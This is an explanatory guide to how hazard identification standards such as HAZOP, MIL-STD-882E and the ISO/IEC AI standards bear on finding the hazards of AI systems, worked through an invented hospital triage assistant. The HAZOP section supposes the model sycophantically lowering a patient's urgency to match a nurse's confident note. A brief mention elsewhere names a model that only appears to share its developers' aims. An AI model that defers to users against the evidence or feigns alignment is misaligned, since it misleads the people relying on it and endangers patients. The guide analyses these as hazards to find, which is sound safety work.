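# What compliance with hazard identification standards shows about AI risk coverage

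## What a hazard identification standard is and what a claim of conformance says

A hazard identification standard is a published document that sets out how an organisation should look for the ways a system could cause harm. Such standards predate modern software. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the current form of the United States military standard MIL-STD-882E, whose first version dates from July 1969. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now cite such standards, along with newer ones specific to AI, when customers ask what they have done about safety. A developer that cites one is claiming to have searched for hazards in a certain way, but the customer usually wants to know whether the search found the hazards that matter.

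Take an invented hospital that is considering a triage assistant, a program that reads a patient's account of their symptoms and suggests to the nurse how urgently a doctor should see them. The supplier built it on a general-purpose model, meaning an AI model that has learned from large amounts of data to perform many kinds of task, and a different company developed that model. The hospital's safety officer asks for evidence about hazards. The supplier sends four documents:

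- the report of a HAZOP (hazard and operability) study, in which a team goes through a design part by part and asks how each part could depart from its intended behaviour;
- a list of completed tasks from MIL-STD-882E;
- a signed statement that the supplier follows ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk management;
- a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work.

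None of these is a test result for the assistant.

### Hazards, coverage and diligence

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that could lead to harm. In the triage assistant, one hazard would be a tendency to rate a heart attack as non-urgent when the patient reports nausea and tiredness but not chest pain. Definitions vary a little. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition" that could lead to an unplanned event ending in death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a "potential source of harm".

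Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of ISO/IEC 42001, defines it more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty", and the effect can be good or bad. This definition covers business risks, so a supplier that has "identified its AI risks" in this sense may have ranked lost contracts as its top risk.

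Hazard identification is the search for hazards, before anyone judges how likely or severe they are. Coverage is the share of the system's important hazards that the search has found. Diligence means having searched with the care, people and records that good practice expects, whatever the result. A well-staffed team can spend weeks on a new kind of system and still miss the failure that later injures somebody, because nobody on the team had seen anything like it. A hurried supplier can list most of the important hazards with hardly any searching by copying the hazard list of a mature competitor.

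Coverage is the share of the assistant's important hazards that the supplier has identified. The supplier's register, its running list of hazards, shows how many it has identified but not how many exist. A register with 40 important hazards gives 80 per cent coverage if the assistant has 50 in total, but 25 per cent if it has 160.

The bottom half also depends on what counts as important, which the developer often decides. Feakins and colleagues give the example of an influential AI safety framework by Clymer and colleagues, which concentrates on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A search limited to such catastrophes could find every hazard it looked for and still leave out a missed heart attack.

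### Why a safety case needs coverage

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases formally in 1965, and AI developers including Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks. For the triage assistant the argument would run roughly as follows:

1. The important hazards of the assistant are the ones on the register.
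2. The supplier and the hospital have reduced the risk from each of them to an acceptable level.
3. The assistant is therefore safe enough to use at the triage desk.

Tests can support the second step, for instance by checking how the assistant responds to several hundred descriptions of heart attacks without chest pain. The first step is the claim of coverage, and the conclusion does not follow without it, because nobody has deliberately reduced the risk from a hazard that nobody has listed. The worked example by Feakins and colleagues has the same gap. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. To illustrate how to support that claim, they examine two hazardous events: the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could only appear to share its developers' aims. A developer who argued from control of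 these two events to "no catastrophic impact" would also have to argue that there is no third, and Feakins and colleagues note that it is currently unclear which events a developer ought to identify.

No test can directly prove that the first step produced a complete list of hazards. A test can show that the list is incomplete by finding an unlisted hazard, but if it finds none, either the list is complete or the testers looked in the wrong place.

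Letting the assistant work on real patients under supervision and counting the injuries would give useful evidence, but not enough to replace the list. Suppose 3,000 patients pass through a trial and none comes to harm. If the true rate of harm were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, then, the trial rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, and a hospital with 100,000 emergency patients a year could still be harming 100 of them. Even that limit holds only while the patients, the model and the nurses' habits stay as they were during the trial. Feakins and colleagues make a related point about aircraft, which they say are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they fail to crash in tests.

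Coverage therefore has to be inferred from two kinds of evidence. Process evidence is about how people did the work, such as who attended the HAZOP sessions, which guide they used, and whether an auditor found the records in order. Direct evidence is about the system itself, or about what the hazard search found and missed. Examples include test results for the assistant, incident reports from other hospitals, and a comparison of the supplier's register with one that a second team drew up independently. One document can contain both kinds. In a HAZOP report, the attendance sheet is process evidence, and the worksheets, which list the hazards the team found, are direct evidence.

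Conformance means meeting the provisions of a standard, while "compliance" is better kept for meeting a law. Where the provisions concern how to search, conformance is process evidence. It bears on coverage only with the further premise that searches done this way, on systems like this one, usually find most of the important hazards. Whether that premise is true is a question of fact that the standard cannot settle. When people forget this, the result is what safety engineers call "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues explain as a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what its writers already believed.

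### The five standards

Standards contain requirements, which use the word "shall", and guidance, which uses "should". An organisation can conform to a standard without following its guidance, as long as it meets the requirements.

The five standards a buyer is likely to meet differ a good deal in this respect. *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (IEC 61882, 2016), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is a guide to a single technique, with worked examples that include a train protection system and emergency planning. *Risk management* (IEC 31010, 2019) summarises a wide range of techniques and gives advice on choosing among them. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives guidance on managing the risks specific to AI.

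MIL-STD-882E contains requirements, but how many of them apply depends on the contract. If a contract calls for the standard without naming any tasks, only Section 3, on definitions, and Section 4, on the general process, are mandatory. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its policies, roles, reviews and records, not the properties of a product. According to its introduction, an organisation that conforms can generate evidence of its "responsibility and accountability", so a claim of conformance is about the organisation's diligence.

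| Standard | What it is | Current edition | Requirements or guidance | Can an organisation be certified to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61882 | Guide to HAZOP studies | Second, 2016 | Guidance | No |
| IEC 31010 | Guide to risk assessment techniques | Second, 2019 | Guidance | No |
| MIL-STD-882E | US military practice for system safety | Revision E (2012) with Change 1 (2023) | Requirements; tasks apply if the contract names them | No; the government customer reviews the work |
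| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guide to AI risk management | First, 2023 | Guidance | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system standard for AI | First, 2023 | Requirements, with some guidance | Yes |

The last column follows largely from the one before it, because guidance contains no requirements for an auditor to check. If a supplier produces a "certificate" for ISO/IEC 23894, someone has written their own requirements based on the guidance, and the hospital should ask to see them.

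A supplier may present a certificate for the 2026 European version of ISO/IEC 42001, which has the same requirements as the 2023 edition, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence management system* (2026). In 2024 the Joint System Safety Standards Working Group had the job of recommending whether the Department of Defense should revise MIL-STD-882E, cancel it or replace it with a non-government standard. MIL-STD-882E was still in use in May 2026, when a Department of the Air Force safety instruction, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), referred to it.

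General-purpose models put all five under strain because a model learns its behaviour from data and nobody fully specifies it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that techniques such as HAZOP were developed for bounded and predictable systems. Users and researchers also keep finding new abilities after a model's release, so a search completed before then can miss hazards that nobody could yet have described.

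### Who makes the statement

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) provides the vocabulary for claims of conformance. An attestation is a statement, issued after a review of the evidence, that an object has been shown to meet specified requirements. The object can be a product, process, person or organisation.

ISO/IEC call a supplier's statement about its own work a declaration, or first-party attestation. A certification, or third-party attestation, comes from a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. The customer can also do the checking, for example by sending the hospital's own auditors to the supplier's offices. This is second-party work, and the vocabulary has no special word for the resulting statement. A consultant who audits the supplier on its behalf and under its control is still doing first-party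 work, because control matters more here than employment.

Only one of the hospital's four documents, the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, comes from a third party, and the hospital has to take the supplier's word for the other three. An independent audit makes it easier to believe that the supplier met the requirements, but it doesn't change what those requirements cover. The certificate may therefore be the most trustworthy of the four documents but the least informative about patients. The HAZOP worksheets are at least about the assistant, although no outsider has checked them.

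A certificate by itself gives no contractual or legal guarantee. The issuing body can suspend or withdraw it, so the hospital should ask that body whether the certificate is still in force. The hospital should also ask whether the issuing body is accredited. Accreditation is a separate attestation that a certifier is competent and impartial.

### Five questions to put to any claim

1. Which edition, and which clauses? "We worked to MIL-STD-882E" could refer to the whole of the general process or to a single analysis task. The supplier's list should give task numbers, and the hospital should notice which tasks are absent.

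2. Are those clauses requirements or guidance? An auditor could show that the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate was wrong by finding a requirement that the supplier had not met. It is hard to see what would show that the statement about ISO/IEC 23894 was wrong. A contract can change this. If the hospital writes into the purchase agreement that the supplier must carry out a HAZOP study in the manner of IEC 61882, the supplier then owes what was previously only advice.

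3. What is the scope? The certificate might cover the supplier's appointment-booking product and leave out the assistant, and the HAZOP study might predate the latest update of the model. The join between the two companies deserves particular attention. The supplier's team may have examined only its own software, and the developer of the underlying model may never have considered a triage desk. Ziosi and colleagues find that there is no standardised way to list such dependencies when setting the scope, which creates blind spots at the points where one company's work meets another's.

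4. Who attests? The answer should name the party that controlled the work. An outside expert's signature on the HAZOP report does not make it independent if the supplier hired and directed the expert.

5. What did the search produce? This is the only one of the five questions that asks for direct evidence, and the hospital should ask to see the register itself. A good register, on the account of Ziosi and colleagues, records the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used and the changes over time, as well as the risks. Military customers already get something similar: under MIL-STD-882E the contractor must keep a hazard tracking system, to which the government has access, with each hazard, the accidents it could lead to, the measures chosen against it and its current status. With the register in hand, the hospital's own emergency doctors can look for the hazards they would expect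 to find. If the heart attack without chest pain is missing, the claim that the supplier found all the important hazards is false, however good the answers to the other four questions were. If it is there, the doctors have confirmed one entry and can go on to the next hazard they have in mind.

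## Checking a HAZOP study against IEC 61882

The hospital's safety officer opens the HAZOP report first because it is the only one of the supplier's four documents that contains worksheets about the assistant itself. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP* traces the method to the British chemical company ICI in 1963. In a HAZOP of a chemical plant, a team goes pipe by pipe and asks what could make the flow stop, rise, fall or run backwards. Engineers in other fields later adapted the method to software, railways, medical devices and written procedures, and IEC 61882 is a general guide for all of them.

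### How a study runs

IEC divides a study into four stages: definition, preparation, examination, and documentation with follow-up.

A HAZOP study begins when a project manager appoints a study leader, and together they settle the scope, objectives and team. The leader should have no close ties to the system's designers. The designer explains how the system would respond to a fault, the user explains what that would mean in practice, and a recorder takes notes. If a contractor designed the system, the team should include people from both the contractor and the client. For the triage assistant, that would mean a triage nurse and the supplier's engineers. There is also a good case for inviting someone from the company that developed the underlying model.

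To prepare, the leader collects the diagrams and descriptions that show what the system consists of (the design representation) and divides the system into parts, which can be pieces of equipment or steps in a sequence. Each part has a design intent, which IEC 61882 defines as the designer's "desired, or specified range of behaviour" for the part's properties. These include what the part takes in, what it does and where the result goes. Older reports call properties "elements", the term in the 2001 edition.

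During the examination, the leader picks one property of one part and applies a guide word, which stands for a type of departure from the design intent. The table lists the nine usual guide words with an invented example for each.

| Guide word | Meaning | Applied to the patient's account on its way to the model |
|---|---|---|
| No | The intent fails completely | No account arrives |
| More | Quantitative increase | The account is too long, and the software cuts off the end |
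| Less | Quantitative decrease | The patient gives a three-word answer |
| As well as | Something extra | Text from the previous patient comes with it |
| Part of | Something missing | The account arrives without the list of medicines |
| Reverse | Logical opposite | "No chest pain" turns into "chest pain" |
| Other than | Complete substitution | Another patient's account arrives |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | The model starts rating before the patient has finished |
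| Late | Too late by the clock | The account arrives after the nurse has decided |

If the team finds a deviation credible, it identifies possible causes and the consequences, notes existing safeguards, and agrees on any action. IEC advises teams to keep exploring a problem even when a safeguard is in place. The recorder writes down the result and the leader moves on to the next guide word, until the team has covered every property of every part. Afterwards the team agrees on a report, the manager makes sure that named people carry out the actions, and the team re-examines parts of the design where necessary.

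### Which provisions are firm

IEC 61882 is guidance, but some of its sentences are firmer than others. In both editions, the leader "has to ensure comprehensive coverage of the system under study". In the first edition, an accurate and complete design representation is a prerequisite, and the views of the designer and the user are always necessary. The team may add guide words, but only before the examination begins. The minimum record is a list of the hazards and operating problems found, with the follow-up actions. In 2016 IEC added that the completed study has to match the final design intent.

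A study without a design representation or a participating user is hardly a HAZOP as IEC describes it. IEC also rejects names such as "checklist HAZOP" for other techniques. A supplier whose staff met once to go through a published list of AI risks has therefore not done a HAZOP, even if the supplier calls it one on the title page.

IEC 61882 leaves nearly everything else to judgement, including the size of the parts, the order of the guide words, the style of recording and whether the team proposes remedies. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), a white paper from a process safety consultancy, reports that IEC dropped its advice that a team generally has at least four people and rarely more than seven, and removed the clause on audits. An officer who wants a team size to check against can use the New South Wales Department of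 Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), which recommend about five to eight people.

### A worksheet with 192 answers

Suppose the supplier's team divided the triage assistant into six parts, each with a one-line design intent:

1. Intake: record the patient's account of the symptoms.
2. Lookup: fetch the patient's age, medicines and past illnesses from the hospital record.
3. Assembly: combine the account, the record and any notes from the nurse into one text.
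4. Rating: have the model assign one of five urgency levels to that text.
5. Display: show the nurse the level and a short reason.
6. Queue: store the nurse's decision and place the patient in the queue.

The team examined four properties of each part: the information it handles, the source of that information, the activity, and the destination of the result. These match the headings on IEC's example worksheet, with information in place of material. The leader used eight of the nine guide words and left out "reverse", which IEC marked in the first edition as "normally not relevant" to data and control signals. Six parts, four properties and eight guide words give 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 prompts. Choosing the combinations in advance is acceptable, and the 2016 edition describes it as the usual way to save time.

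The team recorded an answer to every prompt. Four of the entries, shortened, are these:

| Part and property | Guide word | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, information | As well as | Text from the previous patient stays in the notes box | The model rates a mixture of two patients | Clear the box for each new patient |
| Assembly, source | Other than | The nurse opens the wrong record | The rating rests on another patient's history | Ask the nurse to confirm name and date of birth |
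| Rating, activity | As well as | The model adds treatment advice | The nurse gives an unsuitable drug | Filter out drug names |
| Rating, activity | Other than | The model refuses to answer | The patient waits without a rating | Tell the nurse to triage by hand |

These are sensible entries, and the other 188 may be just as good. Suppose a nurse types into the notes box: "Anxious, comes in every week, nothing cardiac." The model would have chosen the second most urgent level from the symptoms alone, but with the note it chooses the fourth. AI researchers call this tendency to go along with a confident user sycophancy. The nurse, who wanted a check on a first impression, now feels surer of it, and a patient with a heart attack goes back to the waiting room.

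The worksheet does not list that hazard. The stated intent of the rating step was to assign one of five levels to the assembled text, and the model did so. None of the six design intents specifies what should happen when the nurse's opinion conflicts with the patient's symptoms. Deferring to the nurse therefore does not depart from any of them, and the guide words work by suggesting departures. The missing guide word, "reverse", might have helped, because applying it to the display step suggests advice that flows from the nurse to the assistant.

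The first edition of IEC 61882, published in 2001, warns of this weakness. It says that most written design intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions, and that the team should identify the abnormal conditions itself. It also advises designers to identify all the reasonable use and misuse that users expect, which would surely include a nurse typing an opinion into a notes box. The safety officer can criticise the worksheet for neglecting this advice, but not for breaching a requirement. Primatech points out that no universal standard sets out what a design intent should specify, and that some aspects of it are subtle.

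A better statement of intent would have exposed the problem. If the rating step had to assign "the level that the symptoms and history justify, whatever level the nurse expects", then the guide word "part of" would lead the team to consider a level that only partly follows the symptoms, and they could ask what else might be influencing it. But whoever wrote that intent would already have had the hazard in mind, so someone would have to recognize the hazard at an earlier meeting, without guide words to help. Writing such an intent is harder for a general-purpose model than for a pump, which comes with a full specification.

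### What a conforming study guarantees

The limitations section of the first edition of IEC 61882 states that there can be "no guarantee that all hazards or operability problems will be identified", and that this is true of any identification technique. It also says that the study of a complex system should not depend entirely on HAZOP. Primatech describes several rewritten sentences in that part of the 2016 edition but lists no change to this one.

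IEC asks the leader for "comprehensive coverage" of the system, so that the team skips no part, but this does not mean coverage of the hazards. IEC also says that a comprehensive search needs properties that capture every relevant aspect of the design intent and guide words that capture every deviation. These conditions are necessary, but a team that met them would still have to work out which deviations could hurt somebody. The New South Wales Department of Planning goes further than IEC, saying that using the guide words will explore "every conceivable way" in which operation could depart from the design intention. Even if that were true, the study would miss the nurse's note, because the note causes no departure from the intention as written.

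If the supplier followed the guide and the record is complete and honest, the hospital can rely on the team having considered each of the 192 prompts and written down an answer. The team still had to use its own judgement to choose the parts, state the intents and recognise a hazard when a prompt came near one.

The team could follow the procedure and still leave two further gaps. The first is that a HAZOP examines parts one at a time, while some serious hazards arise from several parts together. Suppose the lookup step returns an old list of medicines, and the display step shortens the reason so much that the nurse cannot see that the rating relied on that list. Each row looks minor by itself. IEC suggests following up such cases with fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could produce it.

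A HAZOP study can also miss whatever the diagrams leave out. If the hospital's staff start using an assistant meant for adults on children, the design representation won't show it. In 2001 IEC stated that a study does not consider activities missing from the representation. The 2016 wording, quoted by Primatech, is that they "might not always be considered". As a partial remedy, IEC now recommends extra guide words for matters such as access and maintenance, followed by a final "common sense check" against a checklist. At that point the supplier's team could have asked who would really be typing into the assistant, and why. The study report should show whether it did.

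### The case for overlapping prompts

Defenders of HAZOP would object that the example makes the method look more mechanical than it is. The guide words are meant to get experienced people talking, and several of them can usually lead to the same accident. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues call this redundancy a strength because it permits "two bites of the cherry".

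At least four prompts in the triage worksheet could have led the team to the hazard. "As well as", applied to the information in the assembly step, could have suggested that the nurse's opinion arrives along with the symptoms. "Other than", applied to the source in the same step, could have suggested a judgement that comes from the nurse instead of the patient. "As well as", applied to the rating activity, could have led someone to ask what else affects the model's rating. "Late", applied to the display activity, describes a rating that appears after the nurse has decided, which could have led the team to consider the nurse typing the decision in. If the team had a 30 per cent chance of seeing the hazard at each prompt, and the chances were independent, its overall chance of finding the hazard would have been 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent.

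This is a good argument, and it explains why a HAZOP can find things that no single question would have found. But it assumes that the four prompts are independent, and the same people answer all of them. If one of them has seen a model give way to a confident user, any of the prompts may bring it to mind. If nobody in the room has heard of this happening, the chance of finding it is close to zero with each prompt, and repetition adds almost nothing. Rushton and colleagues add that redundancy makes the sessions tedious and the team less interested in proposing causes and consequences. They conclude that completeness in practice depends critically on the skill of the leader and the team. For the safety officer, then, the names and backgrounds on the attendance sheet matter as much as the number of prompts. The standard gives no figures for how often real teams miss hazards, so that would have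 to be measured.

### Which records to ask for

The report alone is seldom enough. The officer should ask the supplier for:

- the study plan, with the scope, the parts, their design intents, and what each guide word means for this system;
- the design documents the team used, with revision numbers, including the version of the model and the standing instructions the supplier gives it;
- the combinations of guide word and property that the leader left out, with reasons;
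- the complete worksheets;
- the attendance list for each session, with start and finish times;
- the action list, with a named person and the current state of each action;
- a list of changes to the assistant since the study.

Most of the records needed for this check should already exist. IEC recommends recording the team members at each session, the parts considered, the reasons for excluding any part, and the revision numbers of the drawings. According to Primatech, the 2016 edition adds the marked-up diagrams, the list of guide words and properties, and a formal sign-off by the leader and a manager.

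How much an outsider can check depends on how the team recorded the study. In full recording, the team makes an entry for every prompt. In recording by exception, it writes down only the hazards and problems it found, with the actions. IEC allows both but warns that the shorter style does not document how thorough the study was. If the supplier's worksheet has 23 rows, the officer cannot tell whether the team considered the other 169 prompts and dismissed them or never reached them. Of the ten offshore oil and gas operators that Rushton and colleagues surveyed, some made an entry for every guide word, some recorded only items that led to an action, and others also included hazards that the design already dealt with. Rushton and colleagues found that incomplete records substantially undermine quality checks, but they add that a fuller record does not by itself mean a better study.

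### Reading and sampling the worksheets

A completed worksheet can still lack useful detail. For example, an entry for "part of" on the information at intake might read, "Incomplete data. Cause: user error. Consequence: wrong output. Safeguard: nurse checks. Action: none." That would fit almost any software in any hospital. A more useful entry might record that a patient with a head injury does not mention taking blood thinners, that the model then rates the injury as minor, and that the lookup step would catch the omission only for patients with a record at the hospital. It would also include an action, such as adding a question about medicines, and the name of the person responsible.

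Thin worksheets tend to have the same faults. They give "wrong output" as the consequence without recording what happens to the patient. They repeat one safeguard in many rows, usually the nurse's vigilance, although the nurse may be relying on the model whose mistakes they are supposed to catch. They also repeat phrases word for word for parts of the system that have little in common.

The officer doesn't need to read all 192 entries closely to find this out. If 19 of them are thin, a random sample of 20 has about an 89 per cent chance of including at least one. The officer should go through the sample with a triage nurse and ask someone who attended the sessions to explain each entry. The officer should also look at the combinations the leader excluded, since a single decision can remove many prompts, as when dropping "reverse" removed 24.

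Random sampling tests the quality of existing entries but cannot reveal a hazard missing from all of them. To find missing hazards, the officer can take the ones the emergency doctors have in mind and look for the row where each should appear. The heart attack without chest pain belongs under the guide word "part of" at intake or "less" at rating. If the row exists but describes something else, the team had the right prompt but missed the hazard.

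### Faults that practitioners report

Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, draws on his experience of leading studies to list the ways they go wrong. He writes that two common problems are too little time and a poor or missing design review beforehand. The design review should establish that the design will work before the HAZOP team looks for ways it could fail. If the team meets before the design is settled, it spends the sessions finishing the design and guesses at causes and consequences. If the triage study's worksheet were full of actions such as "decide what the nurse sees", that would suggest its team met too early.

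Attendance records show when a team had too little time. At an assumed five minutes per prompt, 192 prompts take 16 hours. Haugen and Rausand advise sessions of no more than two hours, so the study would need at least eight. If the supplier's team did everything in one three-hour afternoon, it spent an average of 56 seconds on each prompt. That is enough for many prompts, but probably not for a hazard that nobody has met before. Long days also tire the team, which then stops responding and becomes worse at lateral thinking. Feltoe recommends starting at eight, finishing at three and taking a break every hour after the first session.

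Some faults come from the people in the study. An untrained leader may let the team drift into solving problems instead of finding them. A senior manager can silence everyone else, and a defensive designer answers every deviation with reasons why it can't happen. The worksheet may then show a long run of "not credible" entries against that designer's part of the system. Feltoe thinks even a good team can only approach a complete list "asymptotically", getting closer without ever reaching it.

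A careful team cannot make up for bad drawings and parts lists, because it examines only what they show. Rushton and colleagues were particularly concerned about unusual operating modes such as start-up, shutdown and maintenance, which are likely to be more hazardous than normal running and which companies treated unevenly. The six parts listed for the triage assistant describe only normal use. They leave out network failures, when nurses have to triage by hand after months of relying on the assistant, and the supplier's switch to a new model.

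Switching to a new model is the change most likely to make the report out of date. In Feltoe's view, uncontrolled changes after a study make the HAZOP of the affected areas meaningless. Rushton and colleagues saw little evidence that the size of a modification predicts the size of the threat it brings, so it would not be enough for the supplier to say that the update was small. They also reject a good operating record as a substitute for a study of an existing installation, because even about fifteen satisfactory years would not show that rare, serious faults are absent. The same reasoning applies if the supplier says that the assistant has run for a year elsewhere without trouble.

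If the officer finds that the nurse's note appears in no row, the supplier can rewrite the design intent of the rating step, bring in someone who knows how the model behaves under pressure from users, restore the guide word "reverse", and have the team examine that step again. Nine guide words applied to four properties give 36 prompts, which would take three hours at five minutes each.

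## Checking a safety programme against the tasks of MIL-STD-882E

The supplier's second document is one page long and has this entry under the assistant's name: "MIL-STD-882E: Tasks 201, 202, 204 and 208 complete." The standard has a short core and 25 optional tasks. Ten of these tasks are hazard analyses, and the supplier reports completing four of them.

### The core process

The Department of Defense sets out eight elements, which a programme may go through more than once:

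1. Document the approach to safety.
2. Identify and document hazards.
3. Assess the risk of each hazard, from the severity and probability of the accident it could cause.
4. Identify measures that could reduce the risk.
5. Choose measures and put them in place.
6. Verify that they are in place and that they work.
7. Have the proper authority accept the risk that remains.
8. Keep managing risk for as long as the system is in use.

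MIL-STD-882E sets out its core requirement for hazard identification in a single paragraph. The search must be systematic and cover hardware, software, interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the operating environment. The contractor must consider the whole life of the system and draw on accident data, the abilities of users and lessons from similar systems. These are sensible things to cover, but the paragraph prescribes no technique, team size or stopping point, so either a two-day workshop or a year of analysis could meet it. Elements 3 to 7 then deal only with the hazards the search found.

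### The ten hazard analyses

The 200-series tasks give the search more structure.

| Task | What it takes in | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 201 Preliminary hazard list | The concept; incident reports and lessons from similar systems | A short description of each potential hazard and its causes |
| 202 Preliminary hazard analysis | The proposed design; the best available accident data | Hazards with a first risk assessment and possible remedies |
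| 203 System requirements hazard analysis | Known hazards; laws, standards and specifications | Safety requirements for the design, with a way to verify each |
| 204 Subsystem hazard analysis | The detailed design of each subsystem, including bought-in parts | New hazards within subsystems; a check that requirements are met |
| 205 System hazard analysis | The integrated design and its interfaces, including those with people | New hazards from interfaces and combinations of faults |
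| 206 Operating and support hazard analysis | Procedures, workplaces, staff and maintenance | Hazards from using and supporting the system; warnings and training needs |
| 207 Health hazard analysis | Materials, noise, radiation, physical and mental demands | Health hazards, with estimates of exposure |
| 208 Functional hazard analysis | The functions of each subsystem and component | The consequences if each function fails; a list of safety-critical functions |
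| 209 System-of-systems hazard analysis | The architecture of several connected systems | Hazards that exist only because the systems are connected |
| 210 Environmental hazard analysis | Materials, emissions, disposal plans | Hazards to the environment |

A supplier that carries out the whole series of tasks searches for hazards several times, with more information each time. The stated purpose of both Task 204 and Task 205 is to find hazards that earlier work missed. This repetition is better than overlapping guide words in a single HAZOP session, because the later teams work from a more detailed design and may include different people. A supplier that stops after the early tasks loses most of that benefit.

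The supplier skipped Tasks 205 and 206, the two most likely to expose the hazard that its HAZOP missed, in which a nurse types an opinion into the notes box and the model defers to it. Both tasks require analysts to treat the human as part of the system, receiving inputs and initiating outputs. A nurse's note is one of those outputs, and a team working through Task 206 would have to look at what nurses actually do at the desk. Task 204 contains a similar sentence, but a team that analyses the rating software as a separate subsystem may not count the nurse as part of it. In Task 208, analysts examine what happens if a function is lost, degraded, faulty or mistimed. Deferring to the nurse counts as none of these, so the task has the same weakness as the HAZOP.

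### Reading the contract beside the task list

A contractor has to perform a task only if the contract calls for it by number, and calling for one task does not require any other. The contractor may propose adding or deleting tasks. The Department suggests that programme offices choose tasks by ranking them, roughly estimating the time and effort for each, and then selecting what they can do "within schedule and funding constraints". A task may therefore be missing because the programme lacked the time or money for it, not because anyone judged the hazards unlikely.

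Each task description ends with a list of details for the government to specify. For Tasks 202, 204, 205, 206 and 207, these can include particular hazards or items "to be examined or excluded". The government can therefore narrow a search, and the contractor can still truthfully report the task as complete.

Some customers tailor the whole standard. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *SMC Tailoring of MIL-STD-882E, System Safety* is a 20-page version approved for all of the centre's development, acquisition and sustainment contracts. A space contractor that calls itself "compliant with 882E" may mean it followed this version.

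Suppose the hospital's officer asks for the contract behind the task list and learns that the supplier did the work for an army clinic, on an earlier version of the assistant. Reading the two documents together gives this:

| Task on the list | Detail in the clinic's contract | What it means for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 201 | Review incident reports from the clinic's paper-based triage | The list covers familiar triage errors, perhaps none peculiar to AI |
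| 202 | Exclude staffing and training | Nobody asked how nurses would come to rely on the assistant |
| 204 | Exclude the general-purpose model, as a commercial product | The team analysed only the supplier's own software |
| 208 | Assume adult patients and a nurse at the desk | The functions were never considered for children |

The supplier's claim is true, even though the search left out the model. Without the exclusion, Task 204 would have covered bought-in software. The contractor also has to obtain and use the output of each development phase for software that another team is developing separately. A small supplier would struggle to get that output from the developer of a general-purpose model, so both parties to the contract had a reason to agree to the exclusion.

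If there was no contract, the supplier chose the tasks and filled in the details itself. The officer can still compare the reports with the task descriptions. A Task 204 report, for instance, must describe the system and its boundaries, each method used, the assumptions behind it, and the results. The hospital can also write Tasks 205 and 206 into its purchase agreement and specify that they cover the model.

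### The current edition and the missing successor

The Air Force edition of 27 September 2023, which is Revision E with Change 1, was still current in June 2026. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that the main purpose of Change 1 was to add coverage of harm to civilians from military operations. The Department also reworded the opening of the general requirements in contractually binding language. Hales lists no changes to the hazard analysis tasks, so it matters little for those tasks whether a supplier cites the 2012 or the 2023 text.

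A claim to follow "882F" would refer to a draft that the Air Force wrote in January 2021, according to *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023). The working group then considered replacing the military standard with a civilian one. It identified 31 candidates and found only one worth evaluating in full, GEIA-STD-0010, which it rejected in December 2022. Hales reports that GEIA-STD-0010 had too little guidance on hazard analysis, no mandatory risk matrix, and no requirement for approval before people are exposed to hazards. The group had judged it against ten essential elements, including hazard tracking, licensing and binding language, but none concerned how many hazards people find when they use a standard.

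By October 2024 the group's technical team had identified 62 gaps in Revision E. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, describe a plan to publish Revision F and then decide on a Revision G, but only if the Defense Standardization Council approves keeping the standard. In 2023, IEC representatives also briefed the group on IEC 63187-1, an international project on the safety of complex defence systems. The project appears as a draft in BSI's *BS EN IEC 63187-1 Systems engineering* (2025).

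### Software control categories

For hardware, engineers can often estimate the probability of failure from past failures. The Department considers this "difficult at best" for a software function, and instead has contractors combine the severity of the possible accident with the amount of control the software has to get a software criticality index from 1 to 5. Each index value has a level of rigor, the minimum analysis and testing the software should receive. The table gives the index for accidents in the top severity category, Catastrophic, which includes any death.

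| Software control category | Meaning, in short | Index | Level of rigor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | It acts, and nobody can step in safely in time | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | It acts, but independent safeguards have time to step in; or an operator must act at once on what it displays | 1 | The same |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Someone else must complete its commands, or it informs critical decisions; several independent safeguards exist | 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
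| 4 Influential | It informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 5 No safety impact | It neither controls nor informs anything that matters to safety | 5 | None |

In the first case, the triage assistant is an adviser that shows the nurse an urgency level, and the nurse decides. Category 3 fits this use better than category 4, provided that the hospital has several independent safeguards. For example, the nurse might examine every patient and a doctor might review the waiting room every half hour. That gives index 2. The supplier might prefer category 4 because it requires the least work of the plausible choices, but that category is for "safety-related" information. The Department's definitions reserve this term for less severe accidents, although its matrix provides an index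 for influential software that could contribute to a death.

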